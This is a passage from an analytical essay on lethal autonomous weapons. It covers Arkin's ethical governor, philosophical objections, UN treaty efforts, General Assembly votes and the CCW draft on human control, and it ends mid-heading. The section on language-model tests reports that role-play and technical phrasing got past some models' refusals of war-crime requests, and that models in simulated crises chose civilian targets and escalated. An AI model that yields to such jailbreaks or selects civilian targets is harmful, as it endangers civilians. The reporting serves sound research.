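Arkin's group designed a "responsibility advisor" to answer Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a version in which an operator logs in with a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training. The screen then displays the mission's obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator ticks a box for each. It next displays, in the same way,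 the prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to accept responsibility, and the constraints go to the governor.

One person at the console can stop an attack at any moment. Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, are needed to order an attack that the governor has blocked. The system reports any such override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. The designers thought it might be wiser to leave this override out, so that the robot could err only by not firing. They also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and to whoever translates them into code.

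This leaves a much better record than most battlefield decisions do. But the group's feasibility test showed only that the screens displayed the right obligations to an experimenter playing an ordinary user. It did not test whether operators who tick the boxes understand what the robot will do. They may not, since people often accept software licences without reading the terms.

### The apartment building

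Suppose that an armed drone with Arkin's governor, instead of the commander, makes the decision about the mortar spotter in the apartment building. The software reports an 80 per cent match with the known spotter and estimates 2.2 civilian deaths.

| Step | What the software does | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the man | Compares the 80 per cent match with the minimum | The minimum |
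| Check the prohibitions | Searches for protected places nearby | The list of places, and a distance that counts as "nearby" |
| Check the obligations | Confirms that the orders require an attack | The order to attack mortar spotters, and the limits of the kill zone |
| Estimate the harm | Finds the weapon and position with the lowest expected harm | Figures on who is inside and on what each weapon destroys |
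| Compare harm with importance | Looks up the answer in the table | The spotter's importance, the limits of "low", "medium" and "high", and the table |
| Adapt afterwards | Adds guilt if the damage was worse than the estimate | The weight of each death, and the level at which weapons shut off |

If the minimum is 75 per cent, the attack passes the identity check, but if it is 85 per cent, the drone keeps watching. If the attack passes and staff have given the spotter an importance of 3, the drone may cause "medium" harm. It then fires if somebody has defined "medium" as up to three expected deaths, but not if the limit is two, even though the situation at the building is the same. People made the judgement that the law expresses with the word "excessive" when they chose these numbers beforehand, without knowing who would be inside.

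Armies also use limits of this kind when they require a senior officer's approval for strikes expected to kill more than a certain number of people, but the officer can still refuse a strike that falls below the limit. The governor's operator can also stop an attack from the console, but only if he is watching and acts in time. Otherwise the robot fires once the conditions are met. If its sensors detect that a man is surrendering or injured, it signals nearby troops to take him prisoner. It will hold its fire by itself for someone who is about fifteen, or who has put down his radio and is weeping, only if somebody wrote a constraint for that case in advance.

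Translating the law into code also changes it. The governor's rule on cultural sites blocks every attack near one, whereas Article 53 of Additional Protocol I forbids hostile acts against monuments and places of worship that belong to a people's cultural or spiritual heritage. The article does not protect fighters merely for being near such a site, and it would not cover many cemeteries. The programmers chose the simpler and more cautious rule, which is sensible in a prototype, but an army that wanted to attack a convoy beside a museum would soon ask them to add an exception.

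Arkin later wrote, in a paper for the UN's disarmament office, that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because the robot can act only within the mission it has been given. In the usual terminology, that human is "out of the loop", or "on the loop" if someone is monitoring the robot and can stop it.

### The argument from human failings

Arkin argued that robots did not have to be perfect because the right comparison was with soldiers, whose ethical conduct he considered poor. He took most of his recent evidence in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* from a survey that the US Army's Surgeon General conducted in Iraq in 2006. According to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), an Army team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and asked about ethics for the first time.

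About 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians, which meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent of the whole group thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

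Arkin argued that robots might have six advantages over human soldiers. They feel no fear or anger, and they can wait when they are unsure, two points that Heyns later conceded. They may also have better sensors and can combine more information faster. They need not share the human tendency to bend new evidence to fit existing beliefs, which Arkin thought partly explained why the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot alongside human soldiers could report the crimes it saw, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

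*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a paper that supports Arkin, takes the average human soldier as its standard and calls the number of war crimes that American troops admitted "staggering". The headline figure of 10 per cent does not support that description, because it includes people who had only damaged property unnecessarily. The Associated Press also reported that the survey team chose the units that had seen the most combat, so the percentages do not describe the army as a whole, though they may describe the soldiers who most often have to decide whether to shoot.

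The bigger problem is that the survey measured how soldiers behave but not how robots would. It shows that frightened and angry people mistreat civilians, but a weapon without emotions can also harm civilians if, like a landmine, it cannot recognise them. Arkin and colleagues call it "a major assumption" of their research that robots will be able to tell targets from civilians accurately in the confusion of war. In their demonstrations, the robot had already identified the enemy correctly before the governor began to work. The demonstrations therefore tested what a robot would do with good information, and soldiers also make fewer mistakes when they have good information.

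Software can also misidentify a target, as the *Vincennes* crew did. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot system classified a British Tornado aircraft as an enemy missile, and the Patriot's crew fired, killing both airmen. Unlike one soldier's carelessness, an error in a target profile is repeated in every robot that uses the profile.

Several of the failings also occur in jobs that an autonomous weapon would not do. A drone that attacks convoys does not replace the interrogator, or the Marine who kicks a man at a checkpoint. Arkin lists reasons armies kill civilians, including genocide, punishment and strategic usefulness, and says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. But those aims usually belong to whoever gives the orders. A government that wanted a massacre could delete the prohibitions and would then have an army that never refuses orders.

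Arkin treats even reluctance to kill as a weakness. He cites the American officer S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only about 15 per cent of the infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians have cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures. If the figures were right, they would show that most soldiers had a restraint that Arkin's robot lacks. It seems odd to count that restraint against them in an argument about ethics.

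Arkin's best point is that a machine need not shoot first to save itself. This is a real advantage over an infantryman at a doorway, but not over somebody flying a drone from another continent, who is in no danger either. Arkin himself notes that abuses happen with remotely piloted drones and that distance can numb the people who kill. Still, these problems suggest using the governor together with a human operator. Arkin and colleagues describe a system that warns an operator who is about to break a constraint and makes him pull the trigger a second time. If the software is good at spotting hospitals, it can spot them for a human attacker too.

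The survey team drew a more modest conclusion than Arkin. It found that troops with high levels of anger or combat experience, or signs of mental illness, were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and it recommended better ethics training. Soldiers' frequent failures are a reason to look for improvements, and a well-tested machine might be one. Whether it is depends on how often it attacks the wrong people under the same conditions, and nobody can work that out from how often soldiers lose their tempers.

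### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Arkin's critics usually pointed to things that his robots could not yet do. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wanted objections that would still apply to better-engineered robots. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they thought existing objections were too often contingent, or dependent on shortcomings that might disappear.

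They begin by arguing that fighting justly takes moral judgement, which no list of rules can replace. Philosophers with very different moral theories accept this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that human affairs are too complicated for rules without exceptions. Followers of Kant need judgement to decide how to describe an action before they can test it against his principle, and W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, one can only study the situation and form an opinion. If a machine can only follow rules, it cannot exercise moral judgement and will eventually make moral mistakes, even with excellent cameras.

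This describes the governor well. It works where the law is close to a rule, as with hospitals. For "excessive", the programmers needed a table, and the people who filled it in did the judging. The argument shows that the governor carries out other people's judgement and has none of its own. The governor is still useful, because even a crude rule against bombing hospitals saves the patients.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that machines can only follow rules. In 2015 that was a fair description of Arkin's design, but many systems now learn from examples. A neural network trained on thousands of decisions by experienced officers might respond to features of a case that none of those officers could state. It would not need a written definition of "excessive", just as a child can learn what "unkind" means without being given a definition. The network still runs on arithmetic, but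 the philosophers doubted that a list of moral rules would be enough, and the network does not contain such a list. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, holds that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because of the restrictions of their coding. The same reply applies to the extent that "coding" means written rules.

Arkin and his colleagues, however, kept opaque machine learning out of the ethical parts of the robot, because an operator who cannot predict what a machine will do cannot fairly accept responsibility for it. The operator can inspect written constraints, but they are crude. A learning system could judge the case of the family in the apartment building with more subtlety, but nobody could confirm beforehand what it would do. The governor's answer to Sparrow therefore depends on its written constraints, which also expose it to the objection from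 Purves and his colleagues.

### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers then suppose that the problem of rules is solved and that a machine decides as well as a person. They think something would still be wrong, because a machine cannot act for reasons. On one view, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act. On another, the fact has to strike you in a certain way when you think about what to do. They argue that a machine meets neither requirement.

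Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon with a sociopath who fights within the law but is indifferent to the deaths, and with a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain race but shoots only lawful targets. Most of us would not want an army to recruit such men deliberately, even if they never broke a rule. The just war tradition, going back to Augustine, also requires a right intention. Purves and colleagues conclude that there is always a serious reason against letting machines decide whom to kill, but they accept that other considerations can outweigh it, for example if machines were much better than soldiers at avoiding wrongful deaths.

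Some of our unease about the racist is practical. We expect him to find excuses when nobody is watching. The sociopath may follow the rules until he meets a case they do not cover, whereas someone who cares about the people in the building will look for another way. Motives matter here because they predict conduct, and in principle we can test a machine's conduct directly. If we stipulate that the machine will behave as well as a conscientious soldier in every case, including unforeseen ones, this part of the unease no longer applies.

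That leaves a preference for better motives when outcomes are equal, which they rarely are. A patient choosing between a vain surgeon who loses one patient in a hundred and a kind one who loses three would be wise to choose the vain one. Civilians near a battle have at least as much reason to care about results. Purves and his colleagues acknowledge an awkward consequence of their objection. It would apply to a landmine that could recognise soldiers and spare children, because that mine would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which chooses nothing. They reply that the smarter mine's accuracy could outweigh the objection, but it is strange that making a mine able to spare children introduces a moral objection at all.

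It is also unclear whose reasons count. With a missile, they are the reasons of the person who fires it. Arkin's governor compares formulas, so it seems natural to ask in the same way about the reasons of the people who wrote the formulas and sent the robot out. If a machine were sophisticated enough to make its own choices, it would be harder to be sure that it had no reasons. The objection applies only to a machine that can choose but cannot choose for a reason. Such machines may be possible, but that has to be shown, and the philosophy of mind has not settled it. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in the journal *Res Publica*, also disputes the argument. Two of the three philosophers later acknowledged, in Skerker, Purves and Jenkins's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have struggled to explain why it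 should matter so much whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

### What tests of language models have found

Researchers can now test some of this with language models, the software behind chatbots, which learn from vast amounts of text and will answer almost any moral question. Danica Dillion and colleagues, in *Scientific Reports* (2025), asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

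For a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and four language models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were more inclined than the people to do nothing. In a further experiment, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" both to a commander who asked "Should I strike the building?" and to a colleague who asked "Should I call off the strike?"

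John Mavi, Diana Teodora Găitan and Sergio Coronado (2025) sent eight models requests that plainly broke humanitarian law. Most of the models refused, though some explained why much better than others, and an added safety instruction improved the explanations. Technical language and role-play still got past some of the refusals. Recognising a request for a war crime is one of the easier problems in this subject, as is applying the governor's rule about hospitals.

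In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets over several turns in 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average simulated civilian toll of a strike rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Anger cannot explain this rise, so removing emotion from the decision did not prevent escalation.

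Newer models have replaced all of those tested and may well do better. The simulations also used general-purpose chatbots that nobody had prepared for targeting, and the figures do not show what human officers would have chosen in the same crises. They do show that a model can break a rule it can explain, since the same software that can explain the principle of distinction picked civilian targets when trying to win a simulated war.

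Philosophers would want more than correct answers anyway. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* says that moral judgements are about what is right or good and are the point where "thought becomes practical", so someone who judges a strike wrong normally has some motive to stop it. In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly distinguished producing acceptable moral answers from producing them because of the considerations that matter. A model's training data may include an argument so similar to the test question that the model can imitate the reasoning.

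Researchers can partly test whether a model understands a case by changing the details. If its advice about the apartment building changes when the options appear in a different order, but stays the same when a family of eight moves in, it has not understood the case. If, over thousands of new cases, its advice changes with facts like the family's presence and not with the order of the options, it is responding to the right facts, which would be enough for many purposes. This would not show that the family's deaths matter to the model, which is what Purves and his colleagues were asking about. It would not establish Arkin's claim either. For that, researchers would have to give officers and machines the same cases with the same incomplete information, and count the wrongful attacks by each group.

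## The Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026

António Guterres's case against autonomous weapons has always rested on principle, not on the number of wrongful attacks. In September 2018 he told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with the discretion and power to take human life was "morally repugnant". That November, at a technology conference in Lisbon and a peace forum in Paris, he also called them "politically unacceptable" and asked states to ban them. He and his staff have repeated the phrase ever since. Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office in Geneva used it in August 2026, according to Kommersant's *Глава ООН призвал запретить автономное оружие*.

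"Morally repugnant" expresses both a judgement that killing by machine is wrong and revulsion at it. "Politically unacceptable" must mean that governments ought not to accept these weapons, since several are already developing them. Guterres adds that international law "should" ban the machines, which implies that it does not clearly do so now.

### The deadline and the joint appeals

Guterres was at first open to either politically or legally binding measures, and his disarmament agenda of May 2018, *Securing Our Common Future*, offered to support states in drawing them up. In July 2023, *A New Agenda for Peace*, his policy brief for UN members, recommended that they conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, the year of the next CCW review conference and the last year of his second term.

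The treaty he proposed in that brief was narrower than his speeches suggested. It would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight "and which cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and it would regulate the rest. Read literally, the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions. A weapon that hunted soldiers unsupervised but complied with the law would be regulated rather than banned. If killing by machine is repugnant in itself, its lawfulness should make no difference to whether it is banned.

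Three months later, on 5 October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal, published by the ICRC as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*. They called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" and dropped the condition about compliance with the law. They also asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. They wanted limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering where, when and for how long armies use them, what they attack and how much force they apply. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off.

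Their example of an unpredictable weapon was one controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This is misleading, because engineers usually freeze a neural network after training it and before installing it, and a frozen network does not rewrite itself. Its behaviour is hard to predict because nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter. That is a good reason for caution, but it applies in different degrees to a program that recognises warships on an open sea and one that recognises fighters in a market.

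On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their 2023 appeal, which had asked states to finish negotiating by 2026. In the text that the ICRC released, they wrote that the world was now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" and that negotiations "must begin now". In November, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a treaty "negotiated and even concluded before the end of this year", as quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). By then the Geneva conference had agreed to two more years of work without promising binding rules.

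Whether autonomous weapons have already killed people depends on how they are defined. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. But Semafor mentions reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, and The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* mentions reports that Russia has killed people in Ukraine with fully autonomous drones. Landmines also count as autonomous weapons, and they have been killing people for more than a century. Guterres and Spoljaric presumably mean machines that search for people, but they did not say so.

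### What exactly should be banned

Guterres has described the weapons he wants banned in several ways. In the 2023 appeal, he spoke of machines that take lives "without human involvement". In a video message to diplomats in New York in May 2025, he said "without human control", according to the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*. At a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, he said "without human control and judgment", Common Dreams reported. Semafor quotes him as adding that the decision to take a life "must remain forever human".

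These speeches are not draft articles, but their differences in wording would matter in a treaty. Somebody always programs an autonomous weapon and switches it on, so a ban on killing without human involvement would prohibit almost nothing. A ban on killing without human control would cover more, depending on what counts as control. If the treaty also required human judgement, an officer who could stop the munition circling above the street, but never considered whether he should, might violate it. The word "discretion", which Guterres used in 2018 and 2025, creates a different loophole, because a government could reply that a munition which compares outlines with a stored profile has no discretion.

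Headlines about a ban on "killer robots" also make his proposal sound broader than it is. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that the 2026 appeal did not call for a blanket ban. Guterres used the more exact phrase "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in his video message to the Geneva conference on 16 November. In it, he called autonomous weapons "merciless" and said they raised humanitarian, legal, ethical and security challenges. He addressed the Security Council eight days later.

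In his May 2025 message, Guterres told diplomats in New York that his 2024 report showed "widespread agreement on some fundamental principles", namely that human control over force is essential and that time is running out. The General Assembly had asked him in 2023 for a report reflecting the full range of states' opinions, and he received 58 submissions from states and groups of states. The first principle leaves so much open that Russia and the United States can both accept it and still reject his call for a treaty. Russia has said that people should keep control of these weapons and that existing law is enough to ensure it. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and opposes a binding treaty. Submissions were also voluntary, and more than a hundred UN members did not contribute.

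### Which arguments depend on the machines' mistakes

Guterres and Spoljaric add practical objections to the moral one. They warn that autonomous weapons will harm civilians, spread "beyond control", and make it harder to establish who is responsible for errors. These arguments all support the same treaty today, but better technology would affect them differently. If engineers built an autonomous weapon that wrongly attacked civilians half as often as soldiers do in the same conditions, the argument about civilian harm would weaken, but the moral objection would remain.

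The argument from civilian harm would then lose most of its force, and within a single battle it would favour using the weapon. Defenders of the technology already argue this way. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the arms company Anduril, said in a television interview quoted by Common Dreams that the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", not between smart weapons and none. He leaves out smart weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. Guterres and Spoljaric could still cite their warning, which Heyns had also given, that governments fight more readily when they see less risk, but that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

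Better accuracy would strengthen the argument from proliferation, because a precise weapon helps its owner kill the people he wants to kill, and not every owner wants to spare civilians. A militia that plans to murder a city's judges would find it much easier with a drone that reliably recognises them. Militias do not sign treaties, so rules would have to work indirectly, by discouraging states from making and exporting such drones. It is uncertain how well that would work, because the parts are cheap and have civilian uses.

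The argument about accountability would still partly hold. There would be fewer wrongful deaths, but the family of a son killed wrongfully would have the same claim to an explanation. In the 2026 appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that responsibility would become "harder to establish". That is a problem of evidence, and Heyns's remedies, such as recorders and named commanders, could reduce it. However, the better a weapon performs in honest tests, the more reasonable it is to use it, so a larger share of the remaining deaths would be ones for which nobody deserves blame.

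The improved weapon would not weaken the claim that killing by machine is wrong in itself, as Heyns pointed out, but the case for the treaty would then depend much more on that claim. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that a failure to act "will cost lives", which assumes that respecting the moral line also saves people. With the improved weapon, respecting the line might lead to more deaths instead, and neither appeal indicates how many deaths it would be worth. Purves and his fellow philosophers accepted that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection, whereas Guterres's "forever" allows no such trade.

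Semafor also mentions a philosopher who argued in 2022 that robots would spare young men and women "the moral burden" of war. Many soldiers suffer for years because of what they have done, and sparing them that would be a benefit. But the burden is one of the things that make people reluctant to kill. Someone would still have to send the robots, and it would be worrying if that person felt no burden either.

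Relying on several arguments at once can win support from more governments, since one that does not care about dignity may still worry about armed groups with drones. But a treaty justified mainly by the mistakes today's weapons make would look out of date once the weapons improved. The bans would last longer if governments openly based them on the moral objection and the danger of proliferation, and justified the limits on time, place and targets by the risk to civilians. Governments could then relax those limits if tests gave them reason to.

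### The General Assembly's votes

Most governments share at least some of Guterres's concern. The General Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Governments vote on each text in the First Committee, which includes every UN member, and then again in the full Assembly, or plenary, which formally adopts it.

| Year | Resolution | Main request | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Plenary (for–against–abstaining) |
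|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 (22 December) |
| 2024 | 79/62 | Consultations in New York, open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 (2 December) |
| 2025 | 80/57 | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 (1 December) |
| 2026 | Draft | Negotiations on rules | 163–5–9 (October) | No vote reported by late November |

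The October 2026 vote was held in the committee, though some newspapers described it as a vote by the General Assembly. The full Assembly usually votes in December. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* reports that the Assembly was due to consider another of the committee's texts early that month.

The totals show broad and stable support but no real trend, because attendance can change them by a dozen votes. In 2023 the number in favour fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in the plenary, where ten fewer states took part. In 2025 it rose from 156 in the committee to 164 in the plenary, where eight more states took part.

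The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and Israel abstained, according to Common Dreams. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that both voted against the 2025 text, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Burundi. Both also opposed the 2026 text. The United States may have switched because its government changed in January 2025, or because the resolutions moved from asking for a report to asking for negotiations. China abstained in both 2025 and 2026. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its position to the AFP news agency as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

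These resolutions do not bind states, but Computer Weekly notes that they can help build consensus. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations. In December 2016 it called a conference to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following July. By October 2025, 74 states had joined, none of which had nuclear weapons. The Assembly could do the same for autonomous weapons without the consent of Russia or the United States, but the countries whose weapons prompted the treaty might not join it. Such a treaty could still discourage investors and suppliers, and might make the weapons less respectable.

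Votes can also be evidence of customary law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that Assembly resolutions can help to show what states believe the law to be. But it found that a long series of resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not show that states believed using them was illegal, partly because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. Few states oppose the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but these call for reports, talks and negotiations. A state that votes for negotiations has not said that the weapons are already illegal, and it may want a treaty because it thinks they are not.

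### Public conscience and opinion polls

Campaigners often cite opinion polls as evidence of the "dictates of public conscience" that the Martens Clause mentions. In one of the best known, Ipsos surveyed 18,795 people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in late 2018. It told them that the UN was reviewing the strategic, legal and moral implications of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were in favour and the rest were unsure. A similar poll in 28 countries two years later also found just over 60 per cent opposed.

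Opposition extended to countries with such weapons. In the 2018 poll it was 74 per cent in South Korea, 60 per cent in China, 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. India was the main exception, with 50 per cent in favour. Ipsos uses online panels, whose members in countries such as India and China are more educated and urban than the general population.

Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. Sixty-six per cent said that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54 per cent said that the weapons would be unaccountable. The moral objection, which Guterres puts first, was the most common reason for opposition. But opponents made up 61 per cent of respondents, so only about 40 per cent of everyone polled gave that reason.

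The question's wording probably increased opposition somewhat. Before giving an opinion, people heard that the UN was examining moral implications, but nothing about how often the weapons or human soldiers make mistakes. Respondents may also have imagined very different weapons, such as a robot firing wildly in a street or a gun shooting down missiles.

*Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, a 2016 paper by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, used two survey experiments to test how circumstances affect Americans' support for autonomous weapons. Respondents became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when that would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that people should be modest about claiming to know what the public thinks of a technology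 it has never seen.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka with a large sample of Americans, separately examined three objections to autonomous weapons: the risk of accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, and the idea that death by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed that the weapons made more errors than systems with human operators. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for dignity made people more likely to oppose the weapons. Public opposition, at least in the United States, therefore seems to rest mostly on concerns that better technology could resolve.

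That does not prove Guterres wrong about the moral line. People will approve of a great deal if it protects their own soldiers. In a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 per cent of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and spare about 20,000 American troops. Few lawyers would conclude from this that the public conscience permits such a strike, and by the same reasoning polls cannot make autonomous weapons unlawful. The Ipsos figures do show that people in very different countries are uneasy about these weapons, which is a good reason for governments to explain themselves before using them.

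Campaigners also appeal to moral authorities, above all Pope Leo XIV. His predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Leo wrote that political and military leaders increasingly avoid responsibility by "delegating" life-and-death decisions to machines. He called this a betrayal of the humanist principles on which civilisation depends. Africanews counts him among those who want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily.

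Leo leads a church of about 1.4 billion people, so governments have reason to listen to him, though people in Delhi or Beijing may not think a pope speaks for their conscience. His argument differs slightly from that of Guterres, who usually describes what the machine does when it selects a person and takes a life. Leo criticises the leaders who hand over the decision. His criticism avoids the question of whether a munition can have "discretion", and it would apply equally to a commander who approves whatever his software recommends.

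## The text on human judgement and control drafted in Geneva

Diplomats drafting an agreement have to define human control, whereas Guterres and the Pope can ask for it without doing so. Since 2017 the diplomats have been trying to settle a definition in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where any party can block a decision. For 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript of the last session. The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS, the UN's term) without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

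Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the talks and kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round. The group adopted its final report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026, which officially still counted as Friday because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

### Four versions of the human role

The experts agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added one about the human role in 2019. Reaching Critical Will, a peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty, reported in its newsletter *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7* that France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to any mention of human control in the new principle. States settled on "human-machine interaction", which should ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international humanitarian law. The phrase excludes very little, because even a soldier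 who switches on a weapon and walks away has interacted with it.

The 18 December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems was much stronger. It described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. The term "context-appropriate" accommodated states that did not want one standard for every weapon. Nobody has time to approve each shot from a gun that protects a ship from missiles, but someone might have time to approve a strike by a munition circling over a town.

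An officer can have either judgement or control without the other. One who could stop a munition but never considers whether to do so has control without judgement. One who studies a valley for a week and then fires a weapon he cannot recall has exercised judgement but given up control.

The United States has been willing to accept text about judgement but not about control. In 2025 it told the group that the phrase combining the two was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states understood its parts differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a post on West Point's Articles of War blog.

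The draft report of July 2026 kept "human judgement and control". Negotiators seem to have changed the order in the last week, since delegates' statements give the phrase as "control and human judgement". The order matters because "human" now describes only the judgement, so a government could claim that a machine may exercise the control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but, according to a United Nations transcript, accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

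| Text | Human role | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" | Factors to consider, such as the operational context |
| Draft, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; deactivation; "due regard for ethical considerations" |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "Human judgement and control" | Detailed measures, and a requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
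| Final report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgement", going by delegates' statements | Measures to put it into practice, without the references to ethics, predictability or explainability |

### What the measures ask of a commander

The December draft spelled out the phrase in a list of measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must". States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, and a human should assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects. The weapons should not be able to change their mission significantly, including by learning while in use, without human intervention. People should be able to switch the weapons off in time, or the weapons should destroy or disable themselves.

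The limits on time, area and number of attacks do the most to prevent wrongful attacks. Suppose that a munition that searches for mortar tubes wrongly attacks one in every 50 people who carry a pipe or a ladder beneath it, and that ten such people an hour pass through each square kilometre. If an army uses these munitions over one square kilometre for two hours, they will encounter 20 of these people and make an average of 0.4 wrongful attacks. Over five square kilometres for a whole day, munitions with the same software will encounter 1,200 and make an average of 24 wrongful attacks, unless the commander has capped the number of attacks.

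A commander who knows these figures can at least compare the danger to civilians with the danger from the mortar, or decide that even 0.4 is too many. He cannot make that comparison without a limit on time or area. The limits therefore make judgement possible but do not ensure that anyone exercises it.

The December draft joined the two requirements of its deactivation rule with "and/or", so an army could release a munition that it cannot recall, provided that the munition destroys itself when its battery runs down. Self-destruction protects a child who might find the munition the next morning, but not a plumber who walks outside with a pipe that could be mistaken for a weapon while the munition is still flying.

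The rule against changing the mission addresses the fear, expressed by Guterres and Spoljaric, of software that rewrites itself. If a drone sent to attack mortars finds none, it must not attack lorries instead. Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding that the final version of this rule allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to a United Nations transcript. Navigation is fairly harmless, but self-protection could cover a great deal, including shooting at anyone who fires on the drone.

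None of these measures requires anyone to consider the particular person the weapon kills. A commander can do all the weighing before activation, for a type of target in a certain place and period, and so could follow every measure and still do what the dignity argument objects to. Türkiye also stated for the record that the text must not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase, and the December measures do not contradict that.

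#### Who has to do the legal assessment

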